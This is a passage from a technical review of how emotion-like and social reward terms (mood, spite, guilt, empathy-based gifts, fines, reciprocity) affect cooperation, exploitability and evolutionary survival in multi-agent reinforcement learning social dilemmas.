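The agents' average payoffs rose too, but the figures for anonymous opponents suggest that the agents had not learned to prefer cooperation. Suppose every agent is in a good mood and has learned that defecting yields a higher payoff. With a mood effect of 0.6, each agent overrides that preference 70 per cent of the time, so both cooperate in 49 per cent of games and both defect in 9 per cent, almost exactly as recorded. With an effect of 0.8, the calculation gives 81 and 1 per cent. The cooperation can therefore come almost entirely from a rule that makes agents in a good mood do the opposite of what they have learned, and a selfish newcomer could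 exploit it.

In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, anonymous agents with an effect of 0.6 both cooperated in 80 per cent of games and both defected in 1 per cent. The override alone would again give 49 and 9 per cent, while agents that had learned to prefer cooperation and explored 10 per cent of the time would give 81 and 1 per cent. The mood seems to have pushed the agents into mutual cooperation, the better equilibrium, and their own estimates then favoured staying there.

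Collenette and colleagues proposed testing the moody agents against other strategies. *Approaching realism in social dilemmas*, a later evaluation of artificial mood in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, found that moody learners could reproduce human behaviour only under some conditions.

### Spite after failure, fairness after success

*Social Value Orientation and Integral Emotions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri, 2023) presents Svoie, a design in which an agent's recent results change how it treats whoever it meets next. The design is based on experiments suggesting that people act spitefully out of wounded pride. In one, participants in an ultimatum game rejected small offers just as often when they didn't know that another person had divided the money as when they did. This seems to conflict with the finding, mentioned earlier, that people accept lower offers from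 a random device. In another experiment, participants who had spitefully rejected an offer were more likely to act spitefully towards new partners, who had done nothing to them.

Svoie agents don't learn a policy by trial and error. Each one starts with a fixed altruistic, cooperative or selfish policy, and has an emotional state *E* that can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. *E* goes up a step when the agent reaches its goal in a round and down a step when it doesn't. The agent then uses an emotional policy with a probability equal to the size of *E*, ignoring the sign:

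- If *E* is positive, it tries to keep the two scores close together, and it accepts trades that help its partner more than itself.
- If *E* is negative, it tries to get as far ahead of its partner as possible, and it accepts only trades that help itself more.

The printed formulas for ranking proposals are the wrong way round, so that the fair policy would favour the largest gap.

The agents played Colored Trails, a bargaining game on a four-by-four board of coloured tiles. Each player gets four coloured chips and can move onto a tile only by spending a chip of the same colour. One player proposes an exchange of chips and the other accepts or refuses. Both then move as close to the goal as they can, and chips spent on the way count double if the player gets there. Collins and colleagues simulated 300 agents over 1,000 time steps, pairing them at random at each step, and repeated each simulation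 three times.

| Population | Average score, fixed policies | Average score, Svoie | Inequality, fixed policies | Inequality, Svoie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic and cooperative | 16.3 | 15.8 | 0.149 | 0.051 |
| Altruistic and selfish | 15.3 | 15.5 | 0.481 | 0.108 |
| Cooperative and selfish | 16.3 | 15.8 | 0.108 | 0.044 |
| All three | 15.9 | 15.7 | 0.324 | 0.085 |

Inequality, measured as the standard deviation of the agents' scores divided by their average, fell sharply in every population. Collins and colleagues had also predicted higher average scores, but these fell slightly in two populations and didn't change significantly in the others. In the population with all three types, altruists went from 9.3 to 14.0 points and selfish agents from 21.8 to 17.2. They explain that altruists became spiteful after others took advantage of them, while selfish agents became fairer after doing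 well.

Much of this effect has a simpler explanation. All agents share the same two emotional policies, whatever their original policy, so the more often they use them, the more alike they become. If an agent reaches its goal in half of its rounds whatever its state, it spends equal time in all five states and follows its original policy only 40 per cent of the time. Any other constant success rate makes that share smaller. The gap between selfish agents and altruists shrank to 26 per cent of its original size, about what one would expect if most behaviour no longer depended on the agent's type. A useful control would switch agents between the same two policies at random. If inequality fell as much, the timing of the emotions wouldn't matter.

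Svoie's spite also affects the next partner, whoever that is. This may protect altruists on average, since they stop giving for a while, but the next partner could be another altruist. Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues' agents at least direct their anger at the opponent who caused it.

### What the emotion names add

Written without emotion words, the anger and fear rules of Yu and colleagues could become the following penalties:

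- u_i = r_i − a·(share of neighbours that defected), if agent *i* cooperated
- u_i = r_i − f·(share of neighbours that cooperated), if agent *i* defected

With one partner and the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, a cooperator facing a defector gets −*a*, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 − *f*. Under inequity aversion, these payoffs are −5α and 5 − 5β, so an anger weight of 3 is equivalent to α = 0.6. Calling the two weights anger and fear, or envy and guilt as in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), doesn't change what the agent learns.

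The earlier results for inequity aversion therefore apply here too, and anger, like envy, makes cooperation harder to reach. An agent with only this penalty learns to defect first to avoid being exploited, whereas an angry person might confront the culprit. For anger to discourage others from defecting, the agent needs a way to retaliate, such as the fines in Harvest.

The two formulas differ when an agent has several neighbours. The earlier cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour. If the defector's other neighbours all defect, the cooperator averages 2.25 points and the defector averages 2. If the agents compare these averages, inequity aversion penalises the cooperator for being ahead of the neighbour that exploited it, whereas the action-based formula penalises it for being exploited. Unequal payoffs don't distort the action-based formula either, but someone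 must first decide which actions count as defection.

*Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (2019) argues that the appraisals used in emotional rewards for learning agents are standard learning heuristics under new names. For example, a bonus for exploring becomes "novelty", and a measure of prediction error becomes "control". It adds that reward functions built from these appraisals are specific to one task and fail to generalise.

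The survey by Moerland and colleagues shows that the same emotion name can stand for different calculations. Researchers have derived fear from pain, from the worst value ever recorded for a state, and from a predicted loss, and they have derived anger from hunger, lack of progress, and falling rewards. They have also measured control differently, in one paper by how often the agent had visited a state and in another by its ratio of successes to failures. Collenette remarks that some simulated emotions seem to be emotions "in name only". We can therefore infer little about one model of anger from results with another.

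Defenders of appraisals can reply that appraisals organise several signals and make the response depend on context. The same low payoff can lead to sadness in one case and anger in another, depending on what the neighbours did. Appraisal theory also suggests conditions a designer may have left out. In psychology, anger involves holding someone responsible and having some power to respond, and neither inequity aversion nor the four rules above check for that power. A designer who added this check might have agents retaliate only when they can identify the defector and bear the loss of payoff.

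Some evidence suggests that appraisals correspond to signals that are useful to learning agents. Pedro Sequeira and colleagues used genetic programming, which breeds formulas by selection and mutation, to evolve extra rewards for such agents. According to *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026), these rewards improved performance on several tasks and resembled appraisals such as novelty and coping potential. In another study in Moerland and colleagues' survey, a robot learned two internal signals that adjusted how it navigated. One responded to progress and made the robot speed up, while the other responded to pain and novelty and slowed it down. The researchers named the signals "happy" and "fear" only after the signals had proved useful, which is a sounder approach than starting with the names.

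An emotional agent and one with the same formula but no emotional vocabulary would be the same agent, so these results do not show that the vocabulary improves performance. The useful comparison is between an agent with several appraisals and one with a simpler social term, the same information and as much tuning. Moerland and colleagues note that some emotional agents in single-agent tasks also received an estimate of their distance from the goal, which the ordinary learners lacked. In social dilemmas, an agent with a fairness appraisal needs information about its neighbours' actions, and that information may explain some of its advantage over plain Q-learning.

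### From payoff tables to larger games

In almost all of these social experiments, an agent chooses between two actions labelled cooperate and defect, and its partner's choice is immediately visible. Colored Trails is richer, but each round still consists of one offer and one reply. In Cleanup, an agent walking away from the river may be free-riding or may have just finished its turn at cleaning, so the rule for anger would have to distinguish the two. A signal of low wellbeing would also face the credit assignment problem.

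The closest tests in larger games are of inequity aversion, which can be equivalent to anger and fear in the Prisoner's Dilemma but compares rewards instead of actions. Most recent work on emotional rewards has addressed other questions. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* reviews studies in which agents used curiosity, happiness and a sense of control as rewards in single-agent tasks such as finding a way through a maze. In 2025, Collins described a planned set of customisable environments for testing whether prosocial methods still work when the rules or the population change. Such a test of appraisals could keep the payoffs fixed and vary only whether a loss came from another agent's choice or from chance.

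## When social rewards can be exploited

An agent that could tell bad treatment from bad luck could stop helping whoever treats it badly. Most of the social terms described so far lack this safeguard, and researchers often call agents with these terms exploitable. They use the word for two different failures. In a collapse, a few selfish agents join a cooperative group, the others stop cooperating, and everyone ends up about as badly off as if no one had a social term. In exploitation, the agent with the social term keeps cooperating while another agent profits at its expense.

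### Meeting a constant defector

A simple test for exploitation is to pair the agent with a partner that always defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, if the agent cooperates, it receives a material payoff of 0 and the partner receives 5; if it defects, both receive 1. The table shows how each social term changes the agent's choice.

| Agent | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Material payoffs (agent, defector) |
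|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Social weight of 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0, 5 |
| Inequity-averse, α = β = 0.6 | −3 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Guilt-averse, θ = 1, believes the partner expects 3 | 0 | −1 | 0, 5 |
| Guilt-averse, θ = 1, believes the partner expects 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Loses 3 points for every defection | 0 | −2 | 0, 5 |
| Loses 3 points for defecting on a cooperator | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |

With θ = 1, the guilt-averse agent cooperates whenever it believes that the defector expects more than 2 points. The defector therefore gains by making the agent believe this. The pair can then reach the exploitative equilibrium described earlier, in which the defector comes to expect 5 points and the agent keeps cooperating to avoid disappointing it.

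The inequity-averse agent passes the test because the defector is never behind, but an agent that starts out ahead can fail. Suppose it leads the defector by 10 points in smoothed rewards, which fade too slowly to affect this example. Cooperating for one round halves the lead and defecting leaves it unchanged, so any β above 0.2 makes the agent cooperate. After a second round of cooperation the two are level and the agent stops, having given up 2 points while the defector gained 8. A partner can exploit inequity aversion by having less, or appearing to, but only until the gap closes, which it never did for the two unequal prisoners described earlier.

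Testing an agent against a constant defector also can't show whether the agent would tolerate a partner that cooperates just often enough to keep the agent cooperating. A selfish learner is a harder test because it can search for such weaknesses.

### What a uniform population shows

Hughes and colleagues described their guilty agents, which are averse to being ahead, as "quite exploitable", citing the need for a uniform population of them in Cleanup. This is more direct evidence of collapse than of exploitation. If selfish agents join and the group's return falls, the guilty agents may have stopped cleaning, or they may have kept cleaning but been too few to keep the orchard supplied. The selfish agents exploited them only if they kept cleaning, and the collective return can be the same in either case.

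Under the reward formula, a selfish agent may or may not be able to exploit a guilty one. A guilty agent that is behind everyone else incurs no penalty, so guilt gives it no reason to clean. But if it is ahead of one poor agent while a selfish agent is far ahead of both, it can still reduce its penalty by cleaning, and the selfish agent may eat most of the new apples. Even in the uniform groups, two agents did most of the cleaning while the others ate, so a selfish agent in an eater's place might have done very well.

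To test whether guilty agents can be exploited, researchers could replace one with a selfish learner and record what each agent earns. They would then have to compare the guilty agents' material returns with what a selfish agent would have earned in the same position. Hughes and colleagues may well be right that their agents can be exploited, but the need for a uniform population doesn't establish it.

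### A selfish learner as the partner

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind with two players. The agent estimates the long-run value of its actions to itself, predicts how its partner will respond, and uses its own value estimates to judge how good the result is for the partner. It then adds a multiple of the partner's estimated value to its own. This concern for the partner changes how the agent compares actions but not the reward itself.

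The researchers paired this agent with a selfish PPO learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator 0. By the end of training, the concerned agent averaged 0.7 points per round and the selfish learner 3.7. The concerned agent was exploited in the strict sense, because always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1. Compared with mutual defection, it lost only 0.3 points per round, while the selfish learner gained 2.7.

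Morri and colleagues also describe their agent as exploited in a Stag Hunt, where it averaged 2.9 and the selfish learner 3.8. That description fits less well because two selfish learners earned only 4 between them, or 2 each. The agent's concern therefore appears to have benefited both players, though its own average varied widely between runs.

The remedy was to give the agent a second policy with the sign reversed, so that it prefers outcomes that are bad for its partner. It switches between the two policies as follows:

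1. After each move, it compares the value of the partner's action with what it would expect from a cooperative partner, using its own cooperative policy as the standard.
2. It adds any shortfall to a running total, which better behaviour can bring back down to zero.
3. When the total passes a threshold, it uses the hostile policy for K steps.
4. It then resets the total and goes back to cooperating.

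In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a partner gains 2 points each time it defects on a cooperator and loses 2 points for each round of mutual defection that replaces mutual cooperation. So if the agent tolerates *n* defections before retaliating, exploiting it is unprofitable in the long run when K is larger than *n*.

The selfish learner learned to cooperate with the switching agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pair earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points per round, compared with 2 for a pair of selfish learners. This held even when the switching agent was still learning both of its policies. In the Stag Hunt, the pair came equally close to the maximum.

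The results were less clear in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can zap each other out of action. The selfish learner cleaned somewhat more with a switching partner than with an always-concerned one, but the pair earned less in total (16 against 18). Two selfish learners earned 14. The ranking of the three pairings is uncertain because there were only five runs and they differed widely. But a zapped agent can't clean, so retaliation in this game prevents some of the cleaning it is meant to encourage.

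### Gifts in proportion to help

An agent can also make its generosity depend on what others do for it. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues gave each agent a rule for handing part of its reward to others. Their method, LASE, asks how much another agent's action helped compared with what that agent might have done instead. At each step, agent *i* does the following for every co-player *j*:

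1. It estimates Q_i(a), the return it can expect after everyone's actual actions.
2. It constructs an imagined version of what *j* can see and uses it to predict how likely *j* was to take each possible action.
3. It averages its own expected return over those possible actions, weighted by their probabilities, while keeping everyone else's actions fixed. This is the counterfactual baseline.
4. It calculates the share of its reward to give to *j*:

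w_ij = ( Q_i(a) − baseline ) / ( (N − 1) · (Q_max − Q_min) )

5. If the result is negative, it gives nothing.

Q_max and Q_min are the expected returns under *j*'s most and least helpful actions. Since no share can exceed 1/(N − 1), an agent can't give away more than it receives. Each agent learns from the reward it keeps plus the gifts it gets.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula becomes very simple. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability *p* and the partner does so, it gives away a share 1 − *p* of its payoff. If the partner defects, the formula yields −*p*, which the rule replaces with 0. Two such agents with the same *p* face these effective payoffs:

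| After gifts | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 5(1 − p) |
| Defect | 5p | 1 |

On average, cooperating is worth 4 − 6*p* more than defecting. This advantage shrinks as *p* rises, because agents that expect cooperation reward it less, and defecting becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds 2/3. The pair should therefore settle at cooperating about two thirds of the time.

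Kong and colleagues used milder payoffs of 1.2 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −0.2 for being exploited. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.83 for these payoffs. In their experiment, the agents reached about 0.93, while selfish learners ended in mutual defection.

A cruder version of LASE treats all of the other agent's actions as equally likely, which fixes *p* at 1/2. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does, so the less accurate prediction gives a stronger incentive to cooperate. In the grid games, the cruder version did only slightly worse than the full one. It also gave away more, with an average gift weight of 0.34 in the Coin Game, compared with 0.22 for the full version.

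### LASE in groups and against free-riders

The researchers tested LASE in the Coin Game, Cleanup and two other grid games. In a sequential Stag Hunt, four agents came close to the maximum total of 20. In a snowdrift game, clearing a pile of snow gives everyone 6 points but takes 4 from the agent that clears it, and the group came close to the maximum of 120. LASE agents also beat selfish and inequity-averse agents in the Coin Game and Cleanup. In a larger Cleanup with eight agents, they collected 56.5 points, against 20.8 for inequity-averse agents and 0.1 for selfish ones.

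In one Cleanup run, a single agent did all the cleaning and ate nothing. In return, the other three gave it more than they gave each other, which narrowed the gap in rewards. Equality was about 0.80, compared with 0.50 among agents trained on the group's total reward.

Two further experiments in Cleanup tested LASE with other kinds of agent. In one, a LASE agent met an agent that always cleaned, one that only tried to eat and one that moved at random. It gave the most to the cleaner and the least to the eater. In the other, Kong and colleagues trained one LASE agent with three selfish learners. Its gifts led one of them to clean, so the LASE agent and the other two could eat. When an agent trained to maximise the group's total replaced the LASE agent, it did all the cleaning and got nothing, although the group earned about as much as it had with the LASE agent. This is a clear case of exploitation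 in a larger game, and the collective return would not show it.

The small game suggests why LASE fares better. A selfish partner accepts gifts and gives none, so a LASE agent protects itself and scores more by defecting while using gifts to reward the partner for cooperating. With the payoffs in the table, the partner gains by cooperating until the LASE agent expects it to do so 80 per cent of the time. At that point the LASE agent averages 3.4 points per round and the partner 1, the same as it would get from mutual defection.

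The social terms in earlier sections change only an agent's own motives, whereas LASE changes the rewards that other agents receive. It therefore needs partners that can accept these rewards and learn from them. A partner with a fixed policy won't change its behaviour, whatever LASE offers.

The rule that replaces negative shares with 0 is another limitation. A defector loses any gifts it was getting but incurs no other penalty, so the threat has no effect on an agent that was getting none. Kong and colleagues left out negative shares because taking reward from an uncooperative agent raised complications they didn't want to address.

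### Adding a penalty

Some of the same researchers later developed a method that responds to defection with fines. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, train a network to predict which of another agent's actions would reduce the observer's reward most. When the other agent takes an action the network rates as harmful, the observer gives up some of its own reward to fine it, and more harmful actions bring larger fines. The observer fines less often if earlier fines haven't reduced defection.

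Their public goods game shows how large the fines must be. Each of five players can contribute 1 point, which is tripled and split equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 and loses 0.4. If the other four each fine a free-rider δ points, contributing is the better choice once 4δ exceeds 0.4, or δ exceeds 0.1. In the experiments, all agents learned to contribute when δ was at least 0.3, even if the punisher lost up to 1.4 points by fining. With δ at 0.2, they did so only if the punisher lost no more than 0.4. Agents evidently had trouble learning from fines just above the threshold when punishers lost many points by fining.

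Reducing ineffective punishment saves money, but it also gives a defector a reason to keep defecting. If fines never change its behaviour, the formula lowers their probability towards zero, so a defector that can afford the early fines could avoid almost all later ones. In Tang and colleagues' main tests, all agents learned with the same method, so none was trying to exploit the formula this way.

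### Learning to return the same treatment

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, made the social term itself depend on how others behave. They trained one selfish agent, the innovator, alongside one or more imitators. An imitator gets its material payoff and a penalty for treating others better or worse than the innovator does:

penalty = (N_imitator − N_innovator)²

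N measures an agent's recent niceness as a sum that decays over time, like a smoothed reward. One version used a hand-written definition of niceness, such as the amount of waste an agent had cleaned. The other used a network that learned to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's future return. In the Coin Game, this network gave an average value of −0.35 to taking the imitator's coin and almost zero to other moves, so it had learned to distinguish harmful moves from harmless ones without labels.

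An imitator is penalized for being much nicer than the innovator, which limits how far the innovator can exploit it. The innovator also has a selfish reason to behave well, since the imitators soon copy any harm it does. The copying must happen within an episode, because an innovator can't learn from a response that comes many episodes later.

With four imitators, the innovator in Cleanup learned to lead regular trips to the river, and several imitators joined. In Harvest, the group first learned to overharvest and then recovered. In the Coin Game, both versions beat selfish learning but did worse than an earlier tit-for-tat method by Lerer and Peysakhovich, which trained separate cooperative and selfish policies and switched between them. Eccles and colleagues think that switching gives the partner a clearer signal than a gradual response does.

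The researchers then took an innovator that had learned to clean and trained several copies of it together, without imitators. Cleaning and rewards quickly fell. The innovator had learned that cooperating raised its reward when imitators were present, and without them it went back to free-riding. Reciprocity can thus protect an agent and get useful behaviour out of a selfish partner without giving that partner any lasting concern for others.

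### Payments that depend on honest reports

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tried to remove the need to choose the size of a payment. Earlier schemes often used a fixed amount. As Altmann and colleagues explain, doubling all the payoffs in a game also doubles the payment needed to sustain cooperation, so a fixed amount can stop working even though the dilemma is the same. In their method, DRIVE, agents exchange differences in reward:

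1. An agent whose latest outcome was at least as good as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The reporting agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. A neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent.

Suppose one agent has been exploiting another in the Prisoner's Dilemma for some time. The defector reports an average reward of 5 and the cooperator's average is 0, so the difference is −5. The defector's reward falls to 0 and the cooperator's rises to 5. The effective payoffs are then the same as with a social weight of 1, and cooperating is better whatever the other agent does.

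This complete reversal takes time. If two agents have been cooperating and one defects once, the other's average is still close to 3, so it sends back −2. The defector ends up with 3, the same as it would have got by cooperating.

Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game and a Harvest game with twelve agents. Agents using DRIVE or a fixed-payment scheme cooperated most while rewards stayed constant. When they gradually changed the scale of the rewards, DRIVE kept working, but the fixed-payment scheme usually deteriorated. They also list inequity aversion as sensitive to such changes, but its thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma depend only on ratios between payoff differences, which rescaling does not change. Its poor results may instead come from its weights, which they took from Hughes and colleagues.

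A more serious weakness of DRIVE is that a defector that doesn't report its reward keeps its 5 points and leaves the cooperator with 0. A selfish agent that could choose whether to take part would therefore stay silent whenever it defected. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that no scheme based on agents' own reports can punish an agent that defects without reporting. The other agent can still protect itself by defecting too, which earns it more without the exchange, so cooperation would probably collapse before one agent could exploit the other for long.

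An agent can penalise an honest partner for cooperating by sending back a false, very low number. In larger groups, honest neighbours can still penalise a defector that reports its rewards, but they can't cancel a false penalty, because the formula uses the lowest difference.

Agents that accept rewards from others can also be exploited. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied the method of Yang and colleagues, in which agents give rewards to influence what others learn. One agent can reward another until it has learned a job that carries a penalty, such as holding the lever in Escape Room, and then stop giving rewards. Chelărescu measured exploitation by comparing what the worker earns, including rewards from others, with what it would have earned as an independent learner. He gave agents an extra action that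 refuses rewards from others. Refusing prevented exploitation, but it usually ended cooperation too.

LASE has a mild version of this problem by design, because the more reliably it predicts a partner will cooperate, the less the partner receives for each act of cooperation. In the two-player game, a partner predicted to cooperate 90 per cent of the time receives only a tenth of LASE's payoff when it cooperates.

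### Costs of making concern conditional

Piche and colleagues call an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. How well this works depends on how good that evidence is and how the other agent responds.

Accidental defections start feuds between tit-for-tat players, and longer punishments make the feuds worse. Suppose agents A and B each punish a single defection by defecting for five rounds, and A defects by accident. B punishes A, but A treats the punishment as a new defection and punishes B in return. A's punishment starts a round later, so A is still defecting when B tries to cooperate again, and B starts another punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each then averages 1.5 points per round instead of 3, and the feud continues until chance interrupts it. Tolerating a few defections before punishing makes such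 feuds less likely to start, but it lets exploiters defect more often without being punished. Morri and colleagues tested their switching agent only with an ordinary selfish learner, so their results don't show how two switching agents would behave together.

Agents can also misjudge each other. In the Coin Game, LASE's gift weights had a standard deviation of 0.19 when an agent had to infer what the other saw, but only 0.05 when it could use the other's real observations. The average weight changed little, so the errors mostly led agents to give rewards at the wrong moments. In Tang and colleagues' method, the size of a fine depends on how an action compares with the worst one available, so an agent can receive the full fine for its worst action even when none of its options does much harm.

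Unequal rewards cause another kind of mistake. If two cooperating DRIVE agents earn different amounts, the difference never disappears, and the one that earns more is penalized even though it is cooperating. The learned version of Eccles and colleagues' method requires agents to have the same actions, observations and payoffs, and they say it doesn't apply to asymmetric games. Morri and colleagues' agents reached full cooperation with unequal payoffs, but the two players still had the same actions, and their payoffs were in the same order.

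Agents whose concern is conditional also neglect anyone who can't repay them. The robots described earlier could learn to spare a cat or free a person trapped in a vat, but a trapped person's actions make no difference to a LASE agent's return, so LASE's formula divides zero by zero and there is no helpful act to reward. In the method of Eccles and colleagues, an imitator would even incur a penalty for rescuing an innovator that had done nothing for it.

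A designer could combine conditional help with a small fixed social weight. An agent with w = 0.1 gives up a point only if someone else gains more than 9. It would return the key in the factory example and still defect against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But it wouldn't spare the cat, because that requires a weight of at least 0.2, which is also where an agent starts cooperating with defectors.

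## Whether guilt and concern for others survive selection

All the agents discussed so far kept their motives regardless of how much they earned. Under selection, agents copy whoever earns most, or designers discard whatever earns least. A social motive then lasts only if agents that have it earn at least as much material payoff as agents without it. Anything the social term adds to an agent's effective reward doesn't count toward that payoff.

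### Why a costly motive loses ground

Suppose a population plays the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout. A share *x* of the agents have a social weight above 0.4, so they cooperate with anybody, and the rest are selfish. In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, a concerned agent averages 3*x* points and a selfish one 1 + 4*x*. The selfish agent therefore earns 1 + *x* more, whatever the share. When 90 per cent of agents are concerned, they average 2.7 points and selfish agents 4.6. If agents copy higher earners, concern disappears and the average payoff falls towards 1.

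Concerned agents do better if they tend to meet each other. Suppose every agent meets its own kind with probability *r* and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Concern can then spread from a few agents if *r* is above 1/3, and it beats selfishness if *r* is above 1/2, whatever share of the population is concerned.

Concern for relatives can survive selection because an agent that helps them often helps carriers of its own genes. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) adds to a learner's reward the rewards of the other agents, each multiplied by *h*, the share of genes the learner has in common with that agent. If helping takes *c* points from the helper and gives *b* to the other, the helper gains when *c* is below *hb*. In the terms used earlier, the social weight is *h*/(1 + *h*). Two agents that share three genes out of four have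 a weight of about 0.43, just enough to cooperate with anybody in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Selection can't remove a motive that has no effect on behaviour. An inequity-averse agent that expects defection will defect, and it earns the same 1 point as a selfish agent. In the Stag Hunt, once more than two thirds of the population hunt stag, stag hunters earn the most, but selfish stag hunters do just as well as concerned ones. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, report a common conclusion of research on evolving preferences, that selection weakly favours agents that care only about material payoff if agents meet at random and can't see each other's preferences. A motive that lowers an agent's payoff therefore needs something to offset that disadvantage, such as a signal that others can see or a population in which similar agents meet more often.

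### Guilt that depends on the partner's guilt

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) looked for conditions under which guilt could spread in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In their main example, each pair plays ten rounds, and a player that cooperates in a round loses 1 point and gives its partner 2.

Every agent has a guilt level, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 after a defection that the agent regards as wrong. When the level reaches the agent's guilt threshold, the agent punishes itself by giving up γ points, and the level falls by 1. An agent with an infinite threshold never punishes itself. The γ points come out of the agent's material payoff, so guilt directly makes others less likely to copy the agent. The guilt penalties for single learners described earlier changed only the reward they learned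 from.

The most important guilty strategy has a threshold of 0. It defects in the first round, punishes itself, and then cooperates. Its rivals include unconditional cooperators, defectors without guilt, and "false penitents", which punish themselves after each defection but keep defecting.

Pereira and colleagues compared two kinds of guilt. With non-social guilt, an agent that defects punishes itself whatever its partner does. With social guilt, it punishes itself only if its partner cooperated or also punished itself for defecting. Otherwise it doesn't punish itself and continues to defect. The table gives average payoffs per round with γ = 1.2.

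| Player | Against a guilty agent | Against a defector without guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with non-social guilt | 0.78 | −1.02 |
| Defector, where guilt is non-social | 1.8 | 0 |
| Agent with social guilt | 0.78 | 0 |
| Defector, where guilt is social | 0 | 0 |

Defectors do better than agents with non-social guilt for any γ, whichever of the two types they are paired with, and they always took over in the simulations. They gain nothing against agents with social guilt, who still benefit from meeting each other.

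For social guilt to have the advantage over both defectors and false penitents in one-to-one competition, γ must satisfy

c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

where *c* is what a cooperator gives up, *b* is what its partner gains, and Ω is the number of rounds. Having the advantage means earning more in a population split equally between the two strategies. In the example, γ must be between 1 and 9. Below 1, self-punishment is so cheap that false penitents can afford it every round. Above 9, a single self-punishment takes away more than the remaining nine rounds of cooperation bring in.

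The range is much narrower when all the strategies compete. In simulations with 100 agents, social guilt was the most common strategy only for γ between about 1 and 1.5. The range widened to between about 1 and 5 when the partner's gain from cooperation was 4 instead of 2. At γ = 1.1, the population spent about two thirds of its time in a state where every agent had social guilt. At higher values of γ, unconditional cooperators can displace guilty agents because the cooperators never have to punish themselves, and defectors then displace the cooperators.

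Agents with a higher threshold tolerate several of their own defections before punishing themselves. This delays cooperation and lowers the upper limit on γ. With a threshold of 3, the limit falls from 9 to 6.

### Lattices and scale-free networks

Social guilt also requires an agent to find out whether its partner feels guilty. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of social and non-social guilt in structured populations*, added a social cost, γ_s, for this effort and let social and non-social guilt compete in the same population. They published a longer version, *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, in 2025. Its payoff table also applies γ_s to some agents with non-social guilt, but its text and the 2023 table do not.

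With the same payoffs as before, social guilt has the advantage over defectors when γ + 11γ_s is below 9. A social cost of 0.5 therefore lowers the upper limit on γ from 9 to 3.5. In a well-mixed population, the social cost also creates a cycle:

1. Agents with social guilt displace defectors.
2. Agents with non-social guilt displace them in turn, because they treat each other the same way without paying to monitor anyone.
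3. Defectors exploit the agents with non-social guilt and displace them.

In such a population, non-social guilt does not persist, but social guilt does if monitoring reduces an agent's payoff only slightly. Social guilt is most common when γ is close to *c*.

Both social and non-social guilt do better when agents interact with and copy only their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues put 900 agents on a square lattice, each with four neighbours. With *b* = 2 and a social cost of 0 or 0.1, social guilt dominated for γ between about 1 and 8. With *b* = 4, unconditional cooperators dominated over much of the range, and social guilt took over only at high values of γ. Some agents with non-social guilt also survived at intermediate values of γ when monitoring had a cost, because clusters of cooperative neighbours partly protected them from defectors.

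The researchers also used scale-free networks of 1,000 agents, in which a few agents have many links. At *b* = 2, the results resembled those on the lattice. At *b* = 4, cooperation was higher than on the lattice over a wide range of costs, and non-social guilt became common throughout the range tested. Guilt does not account for all of this cooperation, since scale-free networks support some cooperation even among agents without emotions. Agents also added up their payoffs from all their neighbours, so those with many links could earn more and had more influence on what others copied.

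### Apologies and people who fake them

The guilty agents in these models defect deliberately in the first round. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, studied agents that mean to cooperate but sometimes defect by accident. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and its partner got 0. In most of their simulations, a pair played 20 rounds on average, and each move had a 1 per cent chance of error.

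The starting point is a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. One accidental defection ends cooperation between two such players. A guilt-prone player behaves the same way, except that it apologises after its own accidental defections and forgives a partner that apologises. The player loses some points each time it apologises. Fakers defect and apologise every round, and their partners believe them with probability *p*.

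An apology benefits a guilt-prone player more than a faker, because it can restore a long period of cooperation. A faker gains only one more round of exploitation before it has to apologise again. If its apologies always worked, a faker would earn 3 points per round minus the points it loses by apologising, while guilt-prone players earn about 2 from each other. Each apology would then have to deduct about 1 point to make faking unprofitable.

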